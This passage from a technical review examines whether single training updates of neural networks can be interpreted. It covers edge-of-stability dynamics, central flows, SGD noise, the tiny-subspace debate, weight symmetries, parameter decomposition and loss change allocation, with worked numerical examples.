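| 8 | 1.48 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.007 |

The first five updates each raise the loss, but together they shrink the difference between a² and b² from 3.64 to 2.33. The run finally settles near (1.45, 0.69), where the sharpness is 2.57, below the limit of 3.33. One step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error in the output, so large errors shrink the difference fastest. Minima on the curve ab = 1 are flatter when this difference is smaller, so the run moves towards a flatter one. Judged by the loss alone, the five updates were harmful, but this run could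 not have converged without them.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found similar behaviour in real networks. The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set, so random sampling could not cause the oscillation. The sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. When the steps were small enough to follow the gradient almost continuously, the sharpness of VGG, an image classifier, rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At that peak, gradient descent would be stable only with a learning rate below about 0.0009.

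At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/η long before such a peak. In one experiment, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01, so 2/η was 200. When the sharpness crossed this limit, the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. The oscillations grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness then stayed at or just above 200, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but declined over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

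To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, the researchers cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of another run. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. Smaller steps can avoid the edge of stability, but training can take longer. In one comparison using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, training took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and 1,000 at a larger one.

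Standard momentum changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η when β is 0.9, and the sharpness levelled off at that value instead. With mini-batches, the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly.

### Central flows: predicting the average of many steps

The exact sequence of swings is hard to predict, particularly when the weights oscillate in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled the average path. Suppose the weights are a distance x from that path along the direction of greatest curvature, u. The gradient at the actual weights is then approximately

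∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the average path, S is the sharpness there, and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness.

When gradient descent steps against this gradient, the term ∇L lowers the loss along the path. The term xSu sends the weights back across the valley. It changes sign whenever x does, so it averages to zero over many steps. The term ½x²∇S always has the same sign, and it pushes the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. Larger swings therefore reduce the curvature that caused them, which explains why training at the edge of stability does not diverge.

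Averaging the expression over many steps gives a smooth path, the central flow:

rate of change of weights = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ² is the average of x², the variance of the swings. Cohen, Damian and colleagues calculated σ² rather than fitting it to data. It is the one value at which the push towards lower sharpness cancels progressive sharpening, so that the sharpness stays at 2/η. A more general version handles several oscillating directions. If the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the path reduces to gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps.

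They tested the prediction by running each optimizer and its central flow from the same starting weights. In a vision transformer trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second direction reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow moved far from them. The central flow also predicted the variance of the swings in each oscillating direction, even though the swings looked erratic.

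The full tests covered six architectures, three on a small image dataset and three on an artificial sorting task, with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. The distance in weight space generally stayed small and was much smaller than for gradient flow. The network's predictions and the smoothed loss curves generally matched too. The fit was worse at large learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt activation functions such as ReLU. The derivation is informal and does not yet cover mini-batches or momentum. All of the networks were small because the calculation takes a lot of compute.

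Cohen, Damian and colleagues write that the raw update in that setting is "dominated by oscillations" and does not show the optimizer's direction beyond the current step. A person who inspects one update would mostly see a swing that the next update largely reverses. The change over a longer stretch of training better describes where the network is going.

The oscillations still have a lasting effect through their variance. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and then removed the term that lowers curvature. The altered path went into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and reduced the loss more slowly. Filtering out the oscillation makes an update easier to read, but the oscillation still affects training.

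### When the gradient is mostly sampling noise

Mini-batches add a random component to every update. Suppose the two-weight network trains on the earlier pair of examples, with targets of 1 and 0.2, one at a time. At a = b = 0.775, its output is 0.6, the best compromise between the two targets. The average gradient there is zero, but neither example's gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first example raises the output to 0.649 and the average loss by 0.0012. If the second example comes next, the output falls to 0.592.

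Each of these steps mostly reflects which example the program drew, and this is easy to read from the step's direction. The effect on that example is also clear, but on average the steps make no further progress. In practice, an update usually combines a small systematic part with a larger random one. Averaging over many batches separates the two, but a single update doesn't show how much of it will last.

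In a deep linear network, the size of the random fluctuations along a mode could indicate which feature is currently developing, even when the direction of any one fluctuation means little. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, showed that these fluctuations are greatest before the network has fully learned the corresponding feature. Their proof assumes a special arrangement of the weights, but experiments without it gave qualitatively similar results. The noise did not fundamentally change the movement from saddle to saddle.

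### Does training happen in a tiny subspace?

High curvature and noise both matter in a dispute over which part of an update reduces the loss. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied classifiers, whose Hessians tend to have about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. The corresponding eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it form the bulk. One of their networks, a handwritten-digit classifier with roughly 90,000 weights, had a dominant subspace of only 10 dimensions.

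They trained with SGD but measured the gradient and the Hessian on the entire training set. In this network and in two image classifiers, the dominant subspace's share of the gradient's squared length was small at first, then rose quickly to nearly 1. For a wider range of settings, they used a test that needs less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its product with the Hessian. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, compared with an estimate of about 0.87 for a random vector inside the dominant subspace. The subspace changed little after roughly the first hundred steps.

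To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the gradient's squared length. If nearly all of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace, a step that keeps only the component in that subspace should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by changing the updates. They trained three small networks on 5,000 digits, 5,000 photographs and 1,000 film-review sentences, with batches of 50 examples. They waited until a running average of the alignment, the length of the gradient's dominant part divided by its full length, exceeded 0.95. They then continued training in three ways:

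- Ordinary SGD applied the whole update.
- Dom-SGD kept only the part in the dominant subspace.
- Bulk-SGD kept only the part outside it.

The subspace was recalculated at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain the results. With Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose in the long run. Bulk-SGD lowered the training loss about as well as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. These results aren't limited to the end of training, because at the switch the photograph classifier had a training accuracy of only about 53% and the sentence classifier about 69%.

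Another experiment by Song and colleagues traced the alignment at low learning rates to sampling noise. When they replaced SGD with full-batch gradient descent partway through a run, the alignment quickly fell to nearly 0, and it returned when they switched from full-batch training to SGD. Yet the two methods followed almost the same path through the space of weights. The noise in SGD was pushing the weights slightly up the steep walls of a valley, where the gradient points mainly back across the valley. The valley floor descended slowly in the bulk directions.

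Their simplest model has two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so its alignment with the dominant direction, x, is 0.999. With their learning rate of 0.0001, an exact gradient step in x lowers the loss by 0.0095, and a step in y lowers it by 0.000025. By any measurement of this single step, x would account for almost all the progress.

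Each SGD step in the model uses one of two examples, chosen at random. One adds 100y to the slope in x and the other subtracts it. At the same point, this noise outweighs the pull towards the floor, so a step in x now raises the loss by 0.003 on average, reversing the conclusion. Steps in y remain tiny but mostly add up. Over 20,000 exact steps, y falls from 1 to 0.14 and its contribution to the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.009. For quadratic losses, *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the general condition under which a dominant-only or bulk-only step lowers the expected loss, which depends on the learning rate, the current weights and the noise.

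Song and colleagues found the same split at the edge of stability, where full-batch gradients align with the dominant subspace because of oscillation rather than sampling noise. Keeping only the dominant part of each update again stopped progress, but removing it did not. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the test to local SGD, in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. Dominant-only updates stalled or diverged, while bulk-only updates closely matched normal training and sometimes converged slightly faster.

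For momentum and Adam, the original observation itself is weaker, because their updates align less with the dominant subspace. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each part, meaning how far the weights moved against that part of the gradient relative to its size. For a transformer's first 1,000 steps, the averages were:

| Optimizer, full batch | Dominant part | Bulk part |
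|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Optimizers with higher rates in the bulk generally trained faster. This is a correlation across a few methods, and the rates varied widely from step to step, but it fits the projection experiments.

The experiments are consistent with Gur-Ari and colleagues' measurement but are strong evidence against the conclusion drawn from it, at least for small networks. The experiments don't show that training needs every direction. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that trained an image classifier in a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. That subspace came from the path the weights had taken in a previous run, not from the Hessian. In the model with x and y, this method would give y, the direction of lasting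 movement, while using the Hessian would give x.

The word "bulk" can also cause confusion here because *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses it for a different set of directions. That paper defines its subspaces by how the finished weights respond to changes in the starting weights. Its apparently opposite result, that training confined to a bulk subspace made no progress, is about those directions.

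The dominant part of an update still affects sharpness. Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness while the loss slowly rose, and Bulk-SGD raised the sharpness faster than ordinary SGD did. Two runs with similar loss curves may therefore reach networks with different curvature, and the dominant part can influence which network training finds even though it contributes almost nothing to the fall in loss.

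## Distributed representations and the argument that single updates are unintelligible

The weights' position on the loss surface helps explain how an update changes the loss, but not what the network learned from it. The question of what a network learned from a single update may have no good answer. Some philosophers argue that the difficulty comes from how training works. Other arguments are based on how networks store information and on the fact that very different weights can compute the same function.

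### Learning opacity

Stein and Raidl use the term learning opacity for a lack of understanding of how a network's weights evolve during training. It covers the paths of individual weights as well as larger patterns, such as how quickly training converges or what kind of minimum it reaches. Earlier writers had narrower concerns. Stein and Raidl cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who wrote in 2018 that researchers don't understand the heuristic procedures that optimize neural networks, and the philosopher Florian Boge, who wrote in 2022 about the opaque way a network alters its function in response to data. Anders Søgaard's 2023 notion of training-opacity comes closest to the question of what an update means. A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say how, in general, its weights came from its training data.

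*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) attributes training-opacity to how sensitive learning algorithms are to small variations in the training set, including the order of the examples. Order matters even in the two-weight network. Starting from a = b = 0.7 with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the example with target 1 followed by one step on the example with target 0.2 gives an output of 0.505. The opposite order gives 0.513. After thousands of examples, nobody could work out the order from the finished weights, but a log of the run would show it. Training-opacity is therefore a weaker objection to interpreting an update when someone has recorded the run. The paper's main subject, "update opacity", is a different problem that affects people who use a deployed model after its developer has updated it.

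*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the training procedure is transparent, since students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of it, and that only the trained network is opaque. This is compatible with learning opacity, because a person can know the update rule perfectly and still not understand what applying it thousands of times produces.

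### Initialization, feedback and data

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to properties that neural network training shares with complex natural systems. One is sensitivity to the starting weights. They cite experiments in which one parameter of the distribution of starting weights determined whether an image classifier learned at all. They argue that this sensitivity limits pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to control what happens and to foresee it roughly without doing the calculation. They don't claim that it prevents an accurate description, since anyone with the code and data can still run the training exactly.

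Stein and Raidl suggest that another property, the feedback between each weight's step and the gradient, may be why researchers have no usable formula for the detailed path of the weights in realistic networks. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalize from them, with the usual risks of statistical inference, such as designing experiments to favour the expected result.

Training is also sensitive to small changes in the data. In an experiment by Koh and Liang that Stein and Raidl describe, an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the image.

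Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because learning depends on these properties. They suspect that trying to reduce it "might be a pipe dream" unless researchers build interpretable algorithms from the start.

These arguments concern predicting and explaining a whole run, and they are weaker against a single recorded step, whose starting weights and batch are already known. Feedback operates between steps. Within one step the gradient is fixed, and running the network before and after the step shows exactly how its predictions changed. An update's role is much harder to establish, but even then the difficulty is mostly in predicting it. Koh and Liang could not have foreseen the effect of their altered image, but they could measure it by training with and without the alteration.

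Stein and Raidl also suggest studying training at a coarser level than single weights. The central flows of Cohen and colleagues do this for oscillating weights. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (de Jong, Meigel and Rulands, 2025) also takes this approach and derives a large-scale pattern from the update rule itself. It measures how well connected each neuron is by multiplying its share of the weights entering its layer by its share of those leaving. Weights in adjacent layers that share a neuron reinforce each other's growth. Neurons that begin slightly better connected therefore gain at the expense of the rest of their layer, and the well-connected neurons link up into channels from input to output.

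De Jong and colleagues found these channels in small ReLU networks trained on four datasets, including handwritten digits and Californian house prices. Channels formed only when the starting weights had a small spread, and some networks without channels were still accurate. The theory predicts channels regardless of the data, so some of the growth in an early update may come from the network's layout and starting weights. Someone who reads all of that growth as information about the training examples could be misled.

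### Many weights that each move slightly

A much older argument starts from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which explained that a network with distributed representations can store a new item without erasing the old ones by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. Each weight helps to store many items, so no item is stored in one particular place. If a network learns this way, no single weight's change will stand out as the one that stored the item.

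A simple calculation shows how tiny weight changes can add up to a large effect on one input pattern but a small effect on others. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and its output is the sum of the inputs times their weights. All the weights start at zero. To raise the output for one pattern to 1, gradient descent changes every weight by 0.0001, up where the pattern has +1 and down where it has −1. Each change adds 0.0001 to the output for that pattern, for a total of 1. For an unrelated pattern, about half the changes raise the output and half lower it, so the output typically changes by only 0.01. Hinton and colleagues call this accumulation of many small changes a "conspiracy effect".

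Now suppose the network stores 1,000 other random patterns in the same way. Each weight has moved 1,001 times by the same amount, so its final value is almost no guide to any one pattern. The first update is still easy to detect from all the weights together, because the output for the first pattern is about 1, with a typical error of 0.32 from the others. With 100,000 other patterns, the typical error would be 3.2, which is large enough to hide the first pattern even when every weight is used.

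The argument holds for single weights but doesn't extend to the whole update. A recorded update contains no interference from patterns in other batches, and its dot product with a pattern is exactly the change in the output for that pattern. In this network the tangent kernel is the dot product of two input patterns, so the conspiracy effect is a special case of the first-order formula.

When storage is distributed, later updates can also remove part of what an earlier one taught. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because its pattern of activity for gorillas is similar, the same change makes it predict that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the corrections remove the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, leaving only the link to the part specific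 to chimpanzees.

### Superposition

Many networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Circuits can overlap in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction in which layers 21 neurons wide implement 64 circuits, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so changing one weight can affect several circuits.

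Superposition creates an ambiguity that remains even when the whole update is known. Suppose a network represents three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An output has two weights, one for each coordinate, and a training step changes them by (0.1, 0). This raises the output by 0.1 when the first feature is present and lowers it by 0.05 when either of the others is.

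A push of 0.1 upwards on the first feature produces this update. A push of 0.1 downwards on each of the other two produces the same update, because the three directions add up to zero. A reader can't tell from the weights which of these happened. They could prefer the first explanation because it involves fewer features, but this is an assumption about the data. The effect on the outputs is the same in both cases, so superposition is a greater obstacle to recovering an update's content than to describing its effect.

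### The same function with different weights

The symmetry of the weights is another reason to distrust interpretations of single weights. Doubling a and halving b in the two-weight network leaves ab unchanged, so the network gives the same output for every input, but the next training step is different. The table compares one step from each pair of weights, using an input of 1, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

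| | a = 0.7, b = 0.7 | a = 1.4, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Movement of a | 0.0357 | 0.0179 |
| Movement of b | 0.0357 | 0.0714 |
| a's share of the predicted fall in loss | 50% | 6% |
| b's share of the predicted fall in loss | 50% | 94% |
| Output after the step | 0.541 | 0.597 |

The shares come from multiplying each weight's slope by its movement, as loss change allocation does to first order. Although the two networks computed the same function and trained on the same example, both weights contributed equally to the learning in the first network, while b accounted for nearly all of it in the second.

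Networks with ReLU neurons have the same symmetry. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) states that, for a single neuron without a bias, multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that this rescaling changes how quickly the incoming weights turn relative to the outgoing ones. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged, so neurons at the same position in two training runs need not correspond.

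The last row of the table is also a problem for interpreting the update as a whole, because the same example moved one network's output about twice as far as the other's. *Path-SGD* (2015) gives a case in which two equivalent networks compute very different functions after a single update. The effect of an update is still meaningful, since anyone can run the second network and check that it learns faster from this example. But to work out that effect, we need to know the scale of the weights as well as the example and the network's current function.

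The difference comes from gradient descent rather than from the method of assigning credit. If we rescale the first network's update along with its weights, a moves by 0.0714 and b by 0.0179. Applying this update to the second network gives an output of 0.541 and an equal split of the credit, as in the first network. Gradient descent instead moves the smaller weight more. *Path-SGD* proposes an update rule that keeps equivalent networks equivalent, and under such a rule the split would be the same in both. Adam's first step in the second network gives 20% of the credit to a and 80% to b. How the credit is split therefore depends on the optimizer and the scaling, even when the function and the data stay the same.

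An update to the two-weight network is easier to understand in the coordinates ab and a² − b² than as separate changes to a and b. The product ab determines the output, and a² − b² describes the balance between the weights. The first network's step raises the product by 0.051 and leaves the balance at zero. Nobody knows in advance which coordinates would make a language model's updates easier to understand.

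### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such coordinates by splitting a trained network's weights into parts that do identifiable jobs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three requirements for these parts, called parameter components. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible to reproduce its behaviour on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version of the method divided the whole network into large components and kept the most influential ones for each example. The stochastic version uses smaller components and learns which ones matter.

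Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version called VPD to a language model. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Each subcomponent measures how much of the pattern v is in the matrix's input, then adds u, scaled by that amount, to the matrix's output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

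A second network estimates a causal importance g for every subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). To test these estimates, VPD replaces each matrix by

∑ m × uvᵀ, with g ≤ m ≤ 1 for each subcomponent,

and trains the decomposition so that the model's output barely changes. The multipliers m can weaken or remove unimportant subcomponents but must leave necessary ones alone. VPD draws some of the multipliers at random and chooses others to do as much damage as possible. This second kind of test catches subcomponents that cancel each other. Removing both might change nothing, even though removing either one would alter the output, so a method that only tried removing them together could wrongly treat both as unimportant. Further penalties encourage the method to use few subcomponents at a time and to split up those that are active too often.

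The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided its 24 internal matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and on average 205 were important at any one token. Many had a recognizable function. For example, in one attention layer, where the model moves information between tokens, a pair of subcomponents detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Others performed computations spread over several attention heads, the units into which researchers usually divide such a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing subcomponents by hand, which is evidence that the subcomponents do what their descriptions suggest.

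The decomposition is still approximate. With every subcomponent in place, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. The decomposed model's output stayed fairly close to the original's under 20 steps of the damage-seeking search, but not under 160. Some subcomponents also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their input. One commenter on a post on the online forum LessWrong, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, expected the method to have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token. This follows from the design, since VPD tells parts of a matrix apart by when they matter to the model's output.

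It is also unclear whether VPD finds the network's own parts or just one convenient division among many. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which is right. Their method, ASPD, ties each component to a feature in the network's activations, of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. To compare methods, they showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the language model was right 62% of the time with ASPD's components and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD's results on the four-layer model may therefore not carry over to larger ones. However, they tested only one matrix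 in each of three models, and ASPD doesn't require its components to survive the damaging removals that VPD uses.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation required by looking only for components that handle chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large remainder. Extracting the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the whole model. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with little effect on other inputs. They did not examine how training stored those sequences in the weights, but a component that holds one memorized sequence would be a natural place to look for updates with readable content.

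### Decomposing an update instead of a finished network

All of these studies decomposed weights after training had finished. Cao and colleagues suggest parameter diffing, which would identify the mechanisms that fine-tuning changed, but leave it to future work. Even this method would compare two models separated by many updates.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) comes closest. It looks for a small set of directions in weight space that can reconstruct gradients from individual examples. These gradients measure how changing the weights would change the network's output, rather than its training loss. The experiments used toy networks that each performed several known computations at once, some in superposition. The results show that gradients can reveal the parts of a small network, but they don't show what a real training step did to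 those parts.

The gradient of a weight matrix at a single token has the same form as one of VPD's subcomponents, uvᵀ. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient for W at one token is gxᵀ, where g here lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A plain gradient step on that token therefore makes the layer respond to the pattern x by adding a multiple of −g. The gradient for a batch is the sum of these terms over its tokens. The terms still need decomposing, because x contains every feature active at that token, while a useful component would ideally respond to only one.

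Expressing an update as a mixture of existing subcomponents would probably miss most of it. The 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed contain about 28 million weights. Strengthening or weakening the 38,912 subcomponents can change those weights in at most 38,912 independent directions, or 0.14% of the total. Real updates may overlap with these directions more than random ones would. But updates can also change which pattern a subcomponent responds to, or create a new subcomponent, and early in training most of the finished model's subcomponents may not exist yet. Interpreting updates in terms of subcomponents would require a decomposition that tracks the subcomponents as they form.

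## Measurements of recorded training runs: which weights and directions reduce the loss

A complete record of a training run is enough to calculate which parts of each update lowered the loss, even without readable components. Loss change allocation does this for individual weights. Later methods use directions in weight space, or follow the loss on each example separately.

### Loss change allocation

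*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced loss change allocation, which Zhou and colleagues also describe. For each weight at each step, the method multiplies the weight's movement by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The result is negative if the weight moved in the direction that lowers the loss, positive if it moved in the direction that raises it, and zero if the weight did not move or the slope was zero. Summing over all the weights gives the change in loss for the step, and summing over the steps gives the change for the whole run.

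The slopes are computed on the whole training set. Plain SGD moves every weight against the batch's gradient, so to first order every weight's movement lowers the loss on that batch. The full-set slopes show which of those movements also lowered the loss over the whole training set.

To allow for curvature, Lan and colleagues calculate the slopes at the start, the midpoint and the end of each step, and count the midpoint four times in the average:

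contribution = movement × (start slope + 4 × midpoint slope + end slope) / 6.

In the two-weight network's first step from a = b = 0.7, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −0.3570 at the start, −0.3479 at the midpoint and −0.3375 at the end. The average over the step is −0.3477, and each weight moves by 0.0357, so each contributes −0.0124 to the change in loss. The total is −0.0248, which matches the actual change. Using only the starting slopes gives −0.0255.

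The correction makes a much larger difference in real networks. When ResNet-20, an image classifier, was trained with SGD, the starting slopes predicted a total fall in loss about 13 times the actual one. The corrected contributions added up to within 0.04% of the actual change. Where the error was too large, Lan and colleagues divided the step into shorter pieces.

The experiments used two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The networks had between 84,000 and 1.4 million weights, and the runs lasted 880 steps on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20, computing the extra gradients took 18–20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for a full run. The method needs several passes through the training data at every step, which makes it impractical for a large language model.

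### Nearly half the weights raise the loss

In an average step, slightly more than half of the weights lowered the loss. The table leaves out weights with no effect, such as those connected to pixels that are blank in every digit. SGD used a momentum of 0.9 except in the first row.

| Network and optimizer | Weights that lowered the loss | Average steps between reversals of a weight's movement |
|---|---|---|
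| Fully connected, digits, SGD without momentum | 53.7% | 3.5 |
| Fully connected, digits, SGD | 57.8% | 13.6 |
| Fully connected, digits, Adam | 55.8% | 12.7 |
| LeNet, digits, SGD | 54.0% | 10.3 |
| LeNet, digits, Adam | 51.8% | 16.9 |
| AllCNN, photographs, SGD | 51.1% | 7.1 |
| AllCNN, photographs, Adam | 50.2% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-20, photographs, SGD | 50.7% | 6.7 |
| ResNet-20, photographs, Adam | 50.3% | 6.8 |

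In an average step of SGD on ResNet-20, which has about 273,000 weights, the weights that lowered the loss outnumbered those that raised it by only about 3,600. Most individual weights lowered the loss about half of the time, so no fixed group did so consistently.

Oscillation is one reason, because momentum can carry a weight past the bottom of a valley and up the other side. Suppose a weight x adds ½x² to the loss and moves from −1 to 0, then to 0.9, back to 0, and on to −0.8. It raises the loss in the second and fourth steps, but overall its part of the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Lan and colleagues found this oscillation in two weights from ResNet-20's last layer, the weight that had lowered the loss most over 150 steps and the weight that had raised it most.

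Sampling noise also contributes. When Lan and colleagues increased the batch size for ResNet-20 to 5,000, a tenth of the training set, the share of weights that lowered the loss rose to 56.2%, but the network did significantly worse on test data. The share stayed between 50.3% and 51.6% at settings where the network still trained well.

A list of the weights that lowered the loss in one step would therefore include about half the network, and many of those weights would raise it a few steps later. Each weight's credit also depends on how the network's weights are scaled, as the comparison of two equivalent networks showed. Most contributions are tiny and a few are very large, and the extreme ones add up to about three times what a bell curve would predict.

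Some steps stand out more clearly than any weight. Lan and colleagues listed the 20 steps at which each layer of the fully connected network lowered the loss most, counting only steps that lowered it more than the steps immediately before and after. Twelve of the 20 were the same for all three layers. When they repeated this for each digit, the layers shared an average of 9.4 steps, compared with 0.4 after each layer's record was randomly shifted by up to two steps. The peaks did not simply follow the size of the gradients or of the weights' movements. Some batches may happen to represent the training set, or one digit, unusually well, which could explain the peaks. These steps would be good candidates for interpreting single updates.

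Measuring the loss separately for each class partly shows what the network learned, which a fall in the total loss doesn't. In the same network, one neuron in the first layer mainly lowered the loss on zeros, and another mainly lowered it on zeros and eights. Lan and colleagues also arranged the contributions of a neuron's 784 incoming weights as an image, and saw a pattern that was not clear in the weights themselves. These contributions are totals over a run, so they show what a neuron came to do but not what it learned from any one update.

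### Layers that raise the loss overall

Adding up the contributions within each layer removes much of the noise. With SGD, every layer of both digit-recognition networks lowered the loss over the whole run. In ResNet-20, the first and last layers raised the loss, while all the others lowered it. The increases from the first and last layers were statistically significant over ten runs.

Lan and colleagues argued that noise could not explain this, because a mini-batch's gradient matches the training set's on average, so each layer should move downhill on average. But this first-order argument ignores curvature. In Song and colleagues' model of a valley, noise made steps across the valley raise the loss on average, even though their average direction was downhill.

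Lan and colleagues' proposed explanation was that the last layer oscillates slightly behind the others. Suppose a weight x adds ½Sx² to the loss, and the other weights determine S. While S is 1, x moves from 0 to 1 and raises the loss by 0.5. The other weights then reduce S to 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.2. When x returns to 0, it lowers the loss by only 0.3. The loss is back where it started, but the changes attributed to x add up to an increase of 0.2, and those attributed to the other weights add up to a decrease of 0.2.

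To test this idea, they reduced the last layer's momentum so that the average age of the gradients in its updates ranged from nine steps down to zero, and left the other layers at nine. As the average age fell, the layer's total contribution changed almost linearly from raising the loss to lowering it considerably. Neighbouring layers eventually began to raise the loss instead. If the optimizer added each new gradient in full, as some software does, reducing the momentum also shortened the layer's steps. Shorter steps probably don't explain the whole result, because cutting the layer's learning rate to a tenth made its contribution about the same as if it were frozen.

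Lan and colleagues also froze layers at their starting weights:

- Freezing ResNet-20's last layer improved both the training loss and the test loss.
- Freezing its first layer made no improvement, because the other layers, especially the next two, then lowered the loss by less.
- Freezing AllCNN's last layer made the final loss worse, although that layer had also raised the loss overall.

The last two results show why a layer's contribution to a change in loss differs from its effect on the final result. If a layer's weights stop changing, the other layers' weights follow a different path, which the record of the original run doesn't contain.

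### High-curvature directions and single examples

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for breakthroughs, moments when a model quickly acquires an ability. An average loss curve can hide them because many sudden improvements at different times add up to a smooth decline. The paper's method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), adapts the earlier accounting by dividing the change in loss on each example among chosen directions in weight space instead of individual weights.

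Analyzing an update by directions instead of individual weights can remove some of the apparent conflict within it. Suppose two weights each rise by 0.1, and an example's loss has a slope of −1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Loss change allocation attributes a fall of 0.1 in the loss to the first weight and a rise of 0.08 to the second. If we instead use the direction in which both weights rise equally, the only contribution is a fall of 0.02.

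The method has four steps:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen.
2. For each example and direction, estimate the change in loss between consecutive checkpoints as slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement², with all three quantities measured along that direction.
3. Add up these changes over time to get a curve for each example along each direction.
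4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The second term in the estimate accounts for the high curvature of the chosen directions. Calculating the curvature for every example would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from how much each example's gradient changes compared with the average gradient. In their tests, this term barely changed the curves. They also discard directions along which the average loss rose during training, because the sharpest directions mostly reflect oscillation, as Song and colleagues found.

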